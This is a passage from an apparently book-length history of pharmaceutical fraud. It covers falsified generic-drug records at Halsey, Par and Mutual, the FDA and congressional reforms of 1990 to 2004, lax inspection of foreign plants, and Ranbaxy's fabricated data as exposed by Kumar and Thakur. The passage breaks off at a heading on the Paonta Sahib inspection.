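Prosecutors alleged that Halsey hid records too. A 1993 indictment charged its former president and four other executives with keeping alternative formulas on "phony cards" that they concealed from FDA inspectors. The batch records shown to inspectors did not mention the unapproved ingredients. Pink Sheet's *Halsey Drug Former President Marcus and Four Other Former Execs Indicted* credited the case to FDA staff working with the FBI, which had run an undercover investigation. The company pleaded guilty to five counts of adulterating a heart drug, quinidine gluconate.

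Halsey's own paperwork had exposed the false exhibit batch by 1990, because the dates of manufacture and delivery were both in files an inspector could read. The cards were not in those files, and reading the official records more carefully might not have helped, since the people who wrote them had left out the real ingredients.

### Vogel's warning about audits

The FDA could not check every application itself, so it relied partly on audits that companies paid for. American Therapeutics hired an independent consultant to review its approved applications. The FDA then checked the first four reviews and found that the consultant had missed false information or discrepancies in all four. In one case, the company had reported a false batch size for thiothixene, a psychiatric drug.

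By then, the Pink Sheet reported, Judge Hargrove had fined American Therapeutics $1 million, the first criminal sentence a generic company received for fraud and obstruction in the investigation. Vogel told the company to shut down until it had settled the matter. It submitted conclusions on all its audits on 17 December 1990 and agreed the next day to stop distribution for a short time. Dingell's subcommittee heard Vogel on 19 December, and Dingell compared company self-audits to a fox watching a chicken coop.

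Four reviews are a small sample, and the FDA may have chosen the most doubtful products. Even so, a consultant the FDA was supposed to be able to trust had failed every time the agency checked.

Par had just audited 95% of its products, but Vogel said that if someone had falsified the records, an audit that relied on them might mean "you are confirming that false records corroborate each other". He urged Par to interview the people named in the records and ask whether the records were correct.

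Many of those people would not talk. Dingell said that 40 or more employees of Par and its subsidiary Quad had hired criminal lawyers. They had good reason to keep quiet while prosecutors were building cases, but as a result the auditors could not get the evidence they most needed.

The Mutual case supports Vogel's advice. During an inspection in July 1989, a senior executive told an FDA investigator that the company had never reprocessed a batch. That November, Mutual was one of the four companies that looked sound. In May 1992 a former production manager told prosecutors that staff routinely ground up soft or sticking tablets, sometimes added more lubricant, and pressed them again without the FDA's approval. They switched batch numbers to keep the sequence unbroken. Everyone the FDA's task force interviewed that summer and autumn confirmed the account, and some employees handed over notes.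 Mutual pleaded guilty in July 1994.

Inspectors also seem to have missed false records at Pharmaceutical Basics. In November 1989 the FDA cited the company only for manufacturing problems, and the subcommittee's December 1990 memo described the applications from its Denver operation as free of fraud allegations. *Drug Scandal Continuing, Dingell Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that within a month of the memo, the company suspended shipments from Denver after discovering that employees had exaggerated to the FDA how much testing they had done. The agency asked it to recall 61 products. Prosecutors later charged a former research manager over one of them, timolol, alleging that its batch record misstated the batch size and the amount of active ingredient.

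### Par's switched Maxzide tablets

Tunkavige had also been deceived while inspecting Par. Par sold a copy of Maxzide, a blood-pressure medicine that Mylan developed and Lederle sold. Tunkavige asked for the tablets left over from the copy's bioequivalence test. On 6 July 1989 R. K. Patel replaced them with tablets from a current production batch, and Par handed those over.

Another Par official saw the switch, and Jeffrey Levine, an executive vice-president, heard about it the same day. But the company did not tell the FDA or Dingell's subcommittee until 21 July. It began a recall three days later.

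Dingell suspected that Par, like Vitarine, had tested the brand-name drug disguised as its own. The FDA suggested that Patel might have wanted to hide that the tablets lacked an ingredient, sodium bicarbonate. Either theory would explain why an executive wanted to keep the original tablets away from a chemist.

The later charges support the FDA's version. According to the 1992 indictment of five former executives, Par made the test batch without sodium bicarbonate, and it passed the bioequivalence test. The formula then failed its stability tests, so Par added sodium bicarbonate, and staff falsified laboratory records so that the first batch appeared to have contained it too, the Pink Sheet reported. The volunteers had therefore taken a Par product, but its formula differed from that of the tablets on sale.

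A court convicted one of the five indicted, the research supervisor Satish Shah, of making a false statement about the drug's formulation and its bioequivalence and stability testing. He was sentenced in April 1993, according to an FDA notice. Par had already pleaded guilty to ten counts of defrauding the agency and agreed to pay $2.5 million.

If the switch had worked, an FDA chemist would have found sodium bicarbonate in the tablets, just as the falsified records said. Dingell thought it "unlikely that a routine inspection would have uncovered this latest fraud" and credited a special investigation begun by the FDA's deputy commissioner, James Benson. The inspector's request for the tablets had forced Par either to produce them or to cheat again. This time there was a witness, but the FDA learned of the switch only because Par told the agency.

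### What proof cost

A discrepancy was often enough for the FDA to propose withdrawing an approval, but prosecutors had to show who had knowingly lied. Ritz said a case took two years to investigate on average. At first each case had two investigators, but later a pair might have to handle two cases at once.

A standard storage box held about 3,000 pages, and Ritz said cases with 600 to 1,000 boxes were not unusual, so one case could involve 1.8 million to 3 million pages. Many were duplicates, but investigators still had to compare them because only one copy of a memo might have a handwritten instruction to make the drug differently. When the task force moved to Beltsville, Maryland, it needed more than a mile of shelving and had to take space on the ground floor because the upper floors could not bear the weight.

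After reading the documents, investigators worked out a theory of the fraud and interviewed employees, often for hours. Ritz said they could have brought thousands of misdemeanour cases, but usually dropped a case if they couldn't prove a felony. They didn't have enough people to prosecute every company where they found fraud.

Ritz recalled about 140 prosecutions of individuals, some of whom were prosecuted more than once, and about 35 of companies by the time he retired at the end of 1999. Counts from 1992 are much lower. In February, the US Attorney's office counted 23 individuals and five companies convicted, according to Pink Sheet's *Ex-PBI and Par Execs Charged with Making False Statements*. In October, the Associated Press counted 29 individuals, seven drug companies and one laboratory, with $20 million in fines.

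The 1992 counts neither confirm nor contradict Ritz's totals, because he counted prosecutions rather than convictions and included seven more years, during which the task force also pursued brand-name companies such as Warner-Lambert. Prosecutors told the Associated Press that they expected to finish by the autumn of 1993, but they were still indicting executives at Mutual in April 1994.

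## The rules written after the scandal, 1990 to 2004

While prosecutors were still bringing cases, the FDA and Congress changed the rules that the companies had exploited. From 1990 the FDA required laboratories to keep samples of the drugs they tested, and it sent inspectors to more plants before approving their products. In 1991 it adopted a policy of freezing applications from companies it had caught falsifying data. In 1992 Congress introduced bans on convicted people and companies, and the FDA set up an office of criminal investigators. These reforms made the frauds of the 1980s harder to repeat in the United States. But more and more drugs came from abroad, where the FDA inspected less often and relied more on companies' promises.

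### Keeping samples out of the company's reach

Vitarine and Bolar had substituted the brand-name drug for their own in bioequivalence tests. The FDA responded with the retention sample rule, which it issued in interim form in November 1990 and made final in April 1993. According to Pink Sheet's *Bioequivalence Samples Must Be Retained for at Least Five Years*, the rule grew out of a February 1988 task force report, written before the scandal became public.

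Under FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993), the company sends the laboratory a supply of its own product and of the brand-name drug, without setting any aside for storage. The laboratory randomly picks which tablets the volunteers will take and keeps the rest in the original containers for at least five years after approval. Because the company doesn't know which tablets will go where, it can't send disguised brand-name tablets for the volunteers and genuine generic ones for storage.

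Manufacturers objected that many products would deteriorate within five years. The FDA replied that its chemists could still identify them. A generic usually contains different binders, fillers and lubricants from the brand, and some products carry a tracer ingredient. Chemists can detect these differences after the expiry date, even if the drug has lost strength.

Some commenters on the rule wanted the company to store the samples itself. The FDA refused, because the company could then swap them. If a laboratory closes, it must hand its samples to an independent third party. The FDA estimated that the scheme would cost about $100,000 a year for 360 applications, or less than $300 each, nearly all of it for extra brand-name drugs.

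The 1993 rule might not have stopped Bolar's swap of June 1989. PharmaKinetics already held those capsules, and Bolar's executives gained access to them by threatening to ruin the laboratory. A laboratory that depends on one client can still give in to such a threat. But the rule requires the laboratory to limit access to the samples, and an inspector ordinarily collects them before approval, whereas Bolar's capsules had been in Baltimore for more than two years.

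Many laboratories did not follow the rule. In *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2004), the FDA said its inspectors frequently found no samples at the test site, and in many cases the laboratory had sent them back to the company. Some doctors who ran tests in their own clinics thought the rule did not apply to them. Some companies assigned doses to each volunteer in advance, so the laboratory could not choose at random. These may have been honest mistakes, but they left the FDA unable to rule out a switch.

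### Inspecting the plant before approval

In 1990 a generic drug company official complained to the inspector general's staff that FDA reviewers "do not go to laboratories or plants as part of their review". That October, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *OIG Oversight of FDA Activities*, the FDA began checking a plant's inspection history before approving a generic application, and inspecting the plant if nobody had done so in the past two years. By 1993 the agency gave priority to new chemical entities, copies of the 200 most prescribed drugs, and drugs whose effective dose is close to a harmful one.

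Under the FDA instructions in force in 2004, inspectors on these visits had to check that the plant followed GMP, that it made the drug as the application described, and that the data were "authentic and accurate". Inspectors had checked data in the 1989 investigation, when they compared manufacturing dates with delivery dates at Bolar and Halsey. The pre-approval programme made this kind of check a regular part of approval.

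Detecting fraud still required inspectors who knew what to ask for. At the request of Dingell's subcommittee, the HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed an inspection by the FDA's Denver office that had missed fraud at a generic drug company. The inspectors had too little training and experience, and they never requested the documents that later revealed the fraud. The inspector general did not name the company, but it may have been Pharmaceutical Basics, which had a plant in Denver.

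Training for FDA investigators remained uneven. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that district offices trained their own investigators and had wide discretion over how they dealt with manufacturers. In *FDA Drug Enforcement Actions* (1994), GAO identified no improper inspections but said the FDA could not be sure that its districts chose and inspected companies fairly.

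The instruction to check that data were authentic did not help much if inspectors looked at the wrong records and verified one copy of a false result against another. At Able Laboratories, they examined only paper printouts, not the electronic records, during all seven pre-approval inspections, according to Spectroscopy (2023). A revised programme with a separate "data integrity audit" did not take effect until 2012. The audit's stated objective, quoted by RAPS (2020), a society of regulatory professionals, is to "audit and verify raw data at the facility".

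### Making the company prove its data

In the 1989 investigation, the FDA had to find false statements one application at a time. Under the Application Integrity Policy of 1991, once the FDA finds a pattern of false data, it can stop reviewing the company's applications, including those in which inspectors have found nothing wrong. The company then has to show that its data are reliable before reviews resume.

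Ritz told FDA interviewers that an isolated false statement was not enough to trigger the policy, and that the agency had not designed it as a punishment. But if the policy made a company miss its chance to be first on the market, the company might never recover the sales, so it had a strong reason to find and report its own false data quickly. The FDA later used the policy against Ranbaxy.

The audit was the weak point. Companies typically show that their data are sound by paying someone to check them, so Vogel's warning about audits that rely on false records also applied here.

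### Bans for people and companies

Congress passed the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992* in May of that year, after finding "substantial evidence that significant corruption occurred" in generic drug approvals. The act's main penalty is debarment, a ban from all or part of the drug business. It requires some bans and leaves others to the government's discretion.

| Who | Reason | What the ban covers | Length |
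|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Federal felony involving a generic application | Submitting generic applications or helping others to | 1 to 10 years; permanent if it offends again within 10 years |
| Individual | Federal felony involving the approval or regulation of any drug | Any work for a company with an approved or pending drug application | Permanent |
| Company or individual, at the government's discretion | Certain lesser or related offences; for a senior manager, knowing of a crime and failing to act | As above | Up to 5 years |

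The compulsory ban on companies applied only to convictions after the Act became law. The Act set no such limit for individuals, so the FDA could ban Ashok Patel of Par in 1994 for payments made in the 1980s.

A convicted person who gives substantial help to investigators can have a lifetime ban cut to as little as one year. This was a useful incentive in an industry where dozens of employees at a single company had hired criminal lawyers and stopped talking. A company can also have its ban shortened or lifted if its leaders did not authorise or recklessly tolerate the crime, and if it has removed everyone involved and promptly disclosed the wrongdoing.

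The Act also provided a faster way to stop sales. Bolar's recall came more than five months after the FDA announced that it would seek to withdraw the approval. Under the Act, if a company has bribed officials or lied about two or more generic drugs and is under active investigation, the government must suspend distribution of the drugs concerned. If it can't tell which drugs the fraud affected, it can suspend all of the company's generics. Drugs are exempt if the fraud probably did not affect their safety and effectiveness, or if patients could not otherwise get enough of them.

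The company ban covers only generic applications. A brand-name company convicted of falsifying data on a new drug could keep submitting new-drug applications, though its convicted employees would have to leave.

Ritz also doubted that anyone was monitoring the bans, and in 2001, nine years after the Act, was "not so sure" that the FDA had an effective way of checking. This was one retired investigator's impression, but Ritz had supplied the court papers on which the system depended, sending them after each conviction to a small group at the FDA's drug centre that decided whether to start a debarment case. At one point officials learned that Raj Matkari, the first person sentenced in the bribery cases, was running or working for a drug company, and they had to ask whether that company could submit applications.

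### Criminal agents who disliked paper

Before the scandal, the FDA had few people trained to investigate crimes. The HHS Office of Inspector General criticised the agency for investigating suspected crimes without involving prosecutors from the start. In Florida, the FDA had little success using ordinary inspections against people who illegally diverted prescription drugs. The inspector general called for a full criminal investigative force.

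Dingell had been pressing for the same thing. According to Ritz, the FDA hired a director for its new Office of Criminal Investigations around 1992. The office started with fewer than 100 people and six field offices, and its agents were fully equipped, with gear that included shotguns and steel-toed boots. Many FDA inspectors had long worked without basic equipment, and they resented agents who told them to get out of the way.

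Ritz thought the office was badly suited to the kind of fraud that led to its creation. Investigating generic drug cases required reading hundreds of boxes of manufacturing records, and the new agents were "not interested in climbing into paper bins and living there for years". As experienced FDA staff left the old generic drug task force, the office replaced them with young agents who knew little about making drugs. Ritz said that by 2001 only two of the task force's agents had come from the FDA's inspection staff, and expected its work on false applications to fade away.

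Ritz had never belonged to the office and admitted knowing little about what it did. The concern was still reasonable. Agents trained in undercover work could get an employee to talk about hidden records, but someone also had to notice that a batch record gave an impossible date.

### Fewer approvals and old habits

Generic approvals fell sharply after the scandal. Senator Orrin Hatch, who co-wrote the 1984 Act, told a House hearing in June 1991 that the FDA had approved 684 generics in 1988, 265 in 1989 and only 60 in 1990, the Pink Sheet reported. The average review by then took more than 30 months, longer than for a new drug. Hatch estimated that waiting that long for copies of ten major drugs about to lose their patents would cost about $2 billion.

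The new rules can't explain most of this fall in approvals, because the retention rule and the inspection policy date from late 1990, when the number was already very low. Consultants hired by the FDA gave other reasons. One, a special agent from the inspector general's office, said the head of the drug centre had slowed the work by having staff re-review data they had already approved. Another said the agency had no formal training programme for its chemists. The consultants found no evidence that the FDA was retaliating against Mylan or Barr for speaking out, but the agent thought it was discriminating against the whole generic industry.

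The FDA was slow to fix the weakness that Charles Chang had exploited. In August 1989 the inspector general recommended assigning applications to reviewers at random. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process* found that branch chiefs were still choosing the reviewers two years later. In May 1991 some chemists had 5 applications waiting and others had 53, so a chief could still delay a company by picking a busy reviewer. When five rival applications for the painkiller ketoprofen arrived on the same day, one reviewer got them all, against FDA policy, and could have decided which company came first.

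The FDA had also written 30 guides to make reviews more consistent. Their subjects included telephone enquiries and the shredding of carbon copies, but the auditors found none that explained how to review an application properly.

A new system for assigning applications to chemists took full effect on 8 June 1992. The oldest application in each branch went to the next available chemist, although the FDA called this random assignment. Chiefs could make exceptions only for a documented reason. Four years after agents searched Chang's home, the system removed most of the discretion he had sold.

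### Factories the FDA rarely saw

By the late 1990s, the FDA estimated that as much as 80% of the bulk chemicals American manufacturers used in prescription drugs came from abroad, and imports of finished drugs were growing too. The law required inspections of domestic plants every two years but set no interval for foreign ones. GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Foreign Drug Inspection Program* (1998) reviewed the FDA's oversight of foreign plants, including its inspection reports on 22 manufacturers in China and 17 in India that the agency inspected between January 1994 and May 1996.

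| | Plants in the United States | Foreign plants |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections | Required every 2 years | 4 to 5 years apart in China and India |
| Pre-approval inspections that found serious violations | 18% | 42% |
| Who classified the findings | Field offices | Headquarters |

Only 11 of the 39 inspections in China and India were routine. The rest related to new applications, so the FDA might inspect a plant before approval and then not return for years. About 3,200 foreign companies had told the FDA they intended to ship drugs to the United States, but the agency had inspected only about 1,100 of them since 1955. Officials could not explain why they had never visited the other 2,100.

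Inspectors abroad usually visited about three plants in three weeks, spending two to five days at each. When they found serious problems and recommended official action, headquarters often downgraded the recommendation. In fiscal year 1996, it did so for 41 of 82 foreign inspections because the companies had promised to make corrections. The next year it did so for 32 of 49. After a downgrade, the FDA usually didn't go back to check whether the company had kept its promise.

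FDA officials argued that photographs, test results and revised procedures could show that a company had fixed a problem. Such evidence may be adequate for a broken machine, but it is poor when the company's honesty is in doubt. At one Indian ingredient maker, an FDA chemist described the impurity testing as "incompetence bordering on fraud". FDA headquarters read the company's reply and accepted the company as a supplier without checking the corrections. The FDA later told GAO that a reinspection had found the plant in compliance.

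Even when headquarters agreed with its inspectors, it acted slowly. It was supposed to issue a warning letter within 15 working days of receiving a report, but the six it sent to plants in China and India were all late, taking an average of 40 working days. It never sent a seventh, to an Indian maker of an antibacterial ingredient, because staff lost track of the case. No one noticed for two years, and the plant kept shipping to the United States.

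In another case, an inspector suspected in April 1995 that a foreign ingredient maker was deliberately hiding test results that showed too many impurities. Before the FDA sent the warning letter on 1 August, an American drug company opened containers from the same supplier and found a herbicide inside.

The FDA drew up a plan in 1997 to inspect the riskiest foreign plants more often. That year it intended to make about 150 routine visits to plants in the top two risk groups but made 60. The official in charge said the agency might never inspect most of the plants in the lower groups.

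The retention sample rule was also weaker abroad. If the FDA suspected fraud at a foreign laboratory, the laboratory "may be asked to consent" to an inspection. The agency could reject the application if the laboratory refused, but it had to suspect fraud first, and it had few inspectors who could notice signs of it.

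## Fabricated data at Ranbaxy and the insider who reported it, 2003 to 2005

World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors caught false data in Ranbaxy's files before the FDA did. In the summer of 2004 they inspected an Indian laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs and found identical results for different patients. Ranbaxy's new head of research ordered an internal inquiry, which found fabricated data behind more than 200 products. The board did not act on it. That December the FDA inspected one of Ranbaxy's plants and found nothing wrong. The agency learned of the inquiry only in the second half of 2005, from the engineer who had run it and had since left the company.

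### Identical results at Vimta

WHO keeps a list of "prequalified" medicines to help governments and aid agencies choose good-quality drugs. Like the FDA, it required generic companies to submit bioequivalence results. Its assessors did not usually inspect the laboratories that produced those results, according to *Three aids medicines will be removed from prequalification list this week*, a news release in the Sudan Tribune. A European directive calling for such inspections had come into force only that May. But WHO had begun to inspect the laboratories systematically, starting with those that had tested drugs for priority diseases.

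One of them was Vimta Laboratories, which Ranbaxy had hired to test antiretrovirals, the drugs that suppress HIV. Eban reports that results from separate patients, which should have varied, looked like photocopies of one another. The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), an extract from Eban's book *Bottle of Lies*, adds that the inspector, Olivier LeBlaye, found that many of the supposed patients did not seem to exist. LeBlaye also found no evidence that Ranbaxy had done the required audits of the laboratory's work.

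WHO removed three Ranbaxy products from its list in August. It then wrote to all makers of HIV medicines in the programme, urging them to verify their data (The Advocate, 2004). In November Ranbaxy withdrew seven more products (aidsmap, *Ranbaxy announces withdrawal of all generic ARVs from WHO list*). Ten days later WHO announced that another Indian company, Hetero, would withdraw six after an inspection (Clayden, *Generic ARVs and WHO prequalification list*). WHO said it had no evidence that Ranbaxy's drugs were substandard. It advised patients who could not get another listed drug to keep taking them, because going without treatment was riskier.

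Vimta's technical director, Harriman Vungal, told Eban that the laboratory had carried out the studies "as required" and had not meant them for use outside India. He said Ranbaxy had sent them to other countries on its own. WHO's account partly fits this defence. According to aidsmap, WHO described "serious discrepancies" between the laboratories' original results and the ones it had received. Someone may therefore have changed figures after they left the laboratory, though that would not explain patients who did not exist.

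### The internal inquiry

Rajinder Kumar, a physician, joined Ranbaxy from GlaxoSmithKline in June 2004 as head of research and development. In August, Ranbaxy sent him to reassure regulators in South Africa, which was buying the company's AIDS drugs. On the flight home, the colleague in charge of bioequivalence studies told him that the problem extended beyond Vimta and AIDS drugs. On 18 August, Kumar asked Dinesh Thakur to find out how widespread it was.

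Thakur was an American-trained engineer who had spent ten years at Bristol-Myers Squibb in New Jersey before joining Ranbaxy in June 2003. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden (2013) of Thakur's court complaint, the job included managing the company's product portfolio. Thakur's department already mapped Ranbaxy's data, so it could ask for records without arousing much suspicion.

Thakur gave each of six project managers a region of the world and told them to compare the company's raw manufacturing data with what it had told regulators there. ThePrint's *How Ranbaxy faked manufacturing data for all drugs not only in India*, another extract from Eban's book, explains that nobody had compiled this information across regions before, because the groups working on different regions almost never shared information. The team could notice when Ranbaxy had used the same results in several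 countries' applications, whereas a government inspector would normally see only the application made to one country.

An official in regulatory affairs told Thakur that Ranbaxy took the greatest liberties where regulators were weakest. Thakur then asked the official's assistant how many applications contained data that did not match the company's records. The assistant guessed 50 to 60% in the United States, about the same in Europe, and 100% in India. These were one employee's spoken estimates, and some mismatches could have come from bad filing. The official disputed Thakur's account of their conversation and told Eban that management had started the inquiry because it did not know about the misconduct. Thakur said the misconduct was common knowledge among senior managers.

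After ten days the team had enough information for Kumar to write a four-page report to the chief executive, Brian Tempest. Of the 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight. Kumar told Tempest that some of the problems seemed to have been apparent for more than a year, with no sign that anyone had tried to fix them. He later showed the board slides that put the number of affected products at more than 200, in more than 40 countries.

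Both figures come from confidential company documents that Eban obtained for Fortune magazine. The Brazilian figure counts products with complete tests, while the worldwide figure counts any product with "elements of data that were fabricated", so a drug with one false batch size counts the same as a drug nobody had tested.

### How Ranbaxy made up its data

Ranbaxy sometimes saved time by skipping the exhibit batch. Chemists developing a product make very small batches, which are cheap and easy to control. Ranbaxy ran its bioequivalence and stability tests on these, and in some FDA applications it described them as much larger exhibit batches. Kumar's slides, *Risk Management for ANDA Portfolio* (2005), give an example from the AIDS drugs, in which the company reported a batch of 2,000 tablets as 20,000. Under the FDA's tenfold limit on scaling up, a batch of 20,000 could support production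 runs of 200,000, a hundred times the size of the batch Ranbaxy had tested. Par had also exaggerated the size of a test batch in the 1980s, but only by a factor of two.

Company scientists told Thakur's team that they had also been ordered to substitute brand-name drugs for Ranbaxy's own in bioequivalence tests, as Vitarine and Bolar had done. The evidence for this claim is weaker because the claim rests on employees' accounts and does not appear in Kumar's slides. Ranbaxy did have executives carry brand-name drugs to India in suitcases. In June 2004, Indian customs stopped one executive with hundreds of undeclared packs of Kytril, an anti-nausea drug. But a generic company needs some of the brand-name product for honest comparisons, and Eban could not establish what Ranbaxy used these drugs for.

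Ranbaxy also took the best results from one market and presented them in other countries as data about the local product, even when the formula was different. The measurements might be genuine, so catching the company required seeing the files for both countries or tracing the results to the batch they came from.

Ranbaxy reported some results without running any tests. Vietnam, Venezuela and Sri Lanka required data covering a drug's whole shelf life before they would register it, and Ranbaxy had made the data up. Kumar estimated that doing the work properly would delay launches there by about two years. Staff had also fabricated chromatograms, the instrument traces that show what a sample contains, for some European products, and some AIDS drugs had no chromatograms. The FDA later confirmed that Ranbaxy had reported stability tests as taking place months apart when it had done them all within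 days of each other.

Ranbaxy was also deceptive about its ingredients. For its HIV drugs, it blended material that had failed purity tests with good material until the mixture passed, according to Kumar's report to Tempest. The drugs could then degrade faster than ones made entirely from good ingredients. In Europe, the company sometimes labelled an active ingredient from an unapproved supplier as coming from an approved one.

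Employees also told Thakur's team that Ranbaxy officials had once prepared for inspectors by forging and backdating a procedure for storing patient data, then leaving the document in a "steam room" overnight to make it look old.

### Curves that matched too well

Kathy Spreen came to the same suspicion from the results alone. She had worked for 15 years at the drug companies Wyeth and AstraZeneca before joining Ranbaxy's American office in May 2004 to guide the company through the FDA's rules. While preparing slides about Riomet, its version of a diabetes drug, she saw that the curve of drug concentration in the blood matched the brand's exactly, and at first she was impressed. About a month later she saw the same thing with Sotret, an acne drug, and began to worry that someone had made up the data.

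Honest studies often give a ratio close to 1, but Spreen was looking at whole curves, and two products are much less likely to match at every point. Even two batches of the same drug from the same plant give slightly different results. So if the match was as close as Spreen remembers, it suggests copied figures more than a switched sample, which would still have shown some random variation.

Spreen asked colleagues in India for the underlying data. They repeatedly promised it, then told her it was a mess they would be embarrassed to send, and they never sent it. When she asked for proof that a plant making an acne gel followed good manufacturing practice, the global manufacturing director offered an "impressive looking" certificate, which sounded to her like an offer to forge one. During a visit to India in 2004, Kumar told her that important test data for many drugs did not exist. She spent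 more than a year trying to persuade senior executives to follow the rules, and resigned in June 2005.

### Kumar's warning to the board

In late 2004, Kumar presented 24 slides that Thakur had prepared to the scientific committee of Ranbaxy's board. The audience included Tempest, chairman Tejendra Khanna, and Malvinder Singh, a grandson of the founder, who then ran the company's pharmaceuticals business. The slides covered AIDS drugs bought under PEPFAR, the American programme that supplies them to poorer countries, but not yet ordinary generics sold in the United States.

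| Products | Problems Kumar reported | What Kumar proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS drugs | Suspect patient data, false batch sizes, missing chromatograms | Repeat the tests, move production to another plant, inform every country where Ranbaxy sold them |
| Brazil and Mexico | Patient and stability data that often did not exist | Repeat Vimta's studies elsewhere, withdraw suspect applications |
| Europe | Some invented chromatograms, some ingredients from unapproved sources | Repeat suspect tests, work out how to report the real sources |
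| Middle East, Asia-Pacific and other markets | Missing data, or data on formulas meant for other markets | Withdraw products not yet launched, agree with regulators on the rest |

Eban writes that Kumar proposed pulling every compromised drug off the market. The slides are milder, proposing to agree on a plan with each regulator for drugs already on sale. Kumar may have gone further in person, and threatened to resign unless he was given full authority to fix the problems.

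Only one director, a scientist, seemed surprised by the findings. According to The Week's extract, another asked Tempest, "Can you not bury the data?" Tempest then told staff to destroy every copy of the slides and take apart the laptop used to make them. Eban's 2013 account of the meeting did not include these two details. Kumar confirmed that account and said the board and senior managers had shown no desire to put things right. He resigned within two days of the meeting.

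Accounts of the date differ. The book extract gives 14 October 2004. In *Ranbaxy's directors did not hear the whistle*, Subramanian reports that Thakur claimed Kumar had addressed a closed board meeting in Thailand in September and the science committee on 21 December. Singh said the board had held no meeting in Thailand. The company's annual report lists the December meeting but none in September. October fits best with Eban's statement that Kumar, who arrived in June, stayed less than four months. The surviving copy of the slides is dated November 2005, but it includes forecasts of lower revenues for 2005 and 2006, so Thakur probably wrote the text in 2004.

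Ranbaxy attributed Kumar's departure to "unforeseen personal problems" and did not announce it until March 2005. One former independent director told Subramanian that the directors had not known of a fraud at the time, and another still did not believe there had been one. Tempest declined to discuss the matter with Eban, and a spokesperson for Singh denied any "impropriety or misconduct".

Kumar's findings later became evidence in an arbitration over Ranbaxy's 2008 sale to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo. In 2016 two of the three arbitrators found that the sellers, led by Singh, had fraudulently concealed an internal report of September 2004 about false data. The third thought the evidence did not prove fraud, according to the Singapore High Court (2018), whose judgment omits the parties' names. Scrip's *Daiichi Arbitration Case Bares Trail Of Deception At Ranbaxy* (2016) reported that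 the Singh family rejected the finding. The family lost its final appeal in Singapore in 2020. Because the arbitrators were deciding what the sellers had hidden from the buyer, their ruling is better evidence that the report existed than that every figure in it was right.

### A clean inspection in December 2004

Some AIDS campaigners praised Ranbaxy for withdrawing seven AIDS drugs that November, because they thought it was dealing with a rogue contractor. Inside the company, executives had decided not to disclose the other problems. They planned to move production of drugs for the American market and HIV medicines for PEPFAR from Dewas, an older plant south of New Delhi, to a newer one at Paonta Sahib. Kumar had also recommended moving the AIDS drugs there, but he wanted the company to run new tests and tell regulators as well. The executives hoped that if they submitted honest data from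 Paonta Sahib, nobody would look into what had happened at Dewas.

FDA inspectors visited the Paonta Sahib plant in December 2004 and passed it. They did not know about Kumar's written report, which Tempest had had for months. The evidence may not have been obvious at the plant, because many of the false data concerned Dewas, small development batches or applications to other countries, and Ranbaxy was still moving production. But when inspectors returned in February 2006 with Thakur's information, they found serious problems.

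Emails that Eban obtained show that executives were worried about Ranbaxy's data just after the clean inspection. On 12 January 2005 the manager of the HIV project wrote, copying Tempest, that the company had been "reasonably successful" in keeping WHO from looking closely at its stability data. The manager did not want another inspection at Dewas until Ranbaxy had fixed its problems there. In February a company scientist refused to send data for an antibiotic application in Spain because the archived figures differed entirely from those Ranbaxy had filed. Another executive objected to filing false data and did not want to end up in "a European prison".

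WHO put Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs back on its list in August 2005. The company said it had repeated the bioequivalence tests at "globally recognised" laboratories, according to aidsmap's *Ranbaxy says seven ARV products are back on WHO list*. Those tests compared how a fresh tablet and the brand delivered the drug into the blood, so they could not address one of Thakur's main concerns, which was how long the tablets would last in a hot, humid climate.

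### Thakur's messages to the FDA

After Kumar left, Thakur had no one to protect him. Three months after the board presentation, internal auditors arrived for what they called a routine review and stayed for ten weeks. In April 2005 the company accused Thakur of looking at pornography on an office computer. Thakur said the corporate IT department had planted the evidence, and he resigned on 24 April.

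On 15 August Thakur opened an email account under a false name and wrote to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil, and to WHO. He posed as a Ranbaxy scientist, wrote in broken English, and claimed that the company was forcing him to falsify data. No one replied. The anonymous emails had few specifics for a regulator to check, and anyone with a grudge could have sent them.

Thakur then wrote to the FDA's commissioner, Lester Crawford, alleging that Ranbaxy was selling "untested, spurious, ineffective medication". This time Edwin Rivera-Martinez, who was responsible for investigations and pre-approval compliance at the FDA's drug centre, answered and asked for a conference call. Thakur had hoped to stay in the background but agreed. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *BBA and others v BAZ and another appeal* (2020) says that the whistle-blower secretly gave the American authorities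 the internal report itself in 2005, so at least one copy had survived.

Company emails from before Thakur resigned support the central claim that Ranbaxy had filed data it could not substantiate. Thakur's later whistle-blower award of more than $48 million might cast doubt on the allegations, but Thakur did not hire a lawyer or learn how such cases worked until 2007, nearly two years after first writing to the FDA.

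Ten days after the call, the FDA announced that it had approved Ranbaxy's zidovudine, an AIDS drug for children. Thakur asked how the agency could approve the drug given what it now knew. Rivera-Martinez replied that the approval predated Thakur's first message, and that the agency could reverse it only with proof of fraud. Thakur's information justified an investigation, but the FDA still had to prove the fraud itself.

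In October 2005 Rivera-Martinez's division asked the FDA's field investigators for high-priority inspections of Dewas, Paonta Sahib and Matrix Labs, which made active ingredients for Ranbaxy's drugs. Kumar had warned in his slides that one Matrix unit would fail a WHO inspection. The division also advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because the informant had said that Ranbaxy "fabricated documents overnight during inspections". But the FDA followed its usual practice for foreign plants and told Ranbaxy almost three months in advance that inspectors were coming.

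## What inspectors found at Ranbaxy's plants, 2006 to 2008

Ranbaxy had almost three months to prepare for the FDA's inspection of its Paonta Sahib plant in February 2006. The inspectors still found hundreds of drug samples stored in refrigerators, which the test plans did not allow, and later checks found thousands of errors in the company's applications. Two years later, inspectors at a neighbouring unit compared signatures with the security log at the gate and found that supervisors had signed for work done on days when they were not at the plant. The FDA also found problems in 2006 at Dewas, the plant Ranbaxy's managers had least wanted anyone to inspect, but judged them "not significant".

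### Five days at Paonta Sahib

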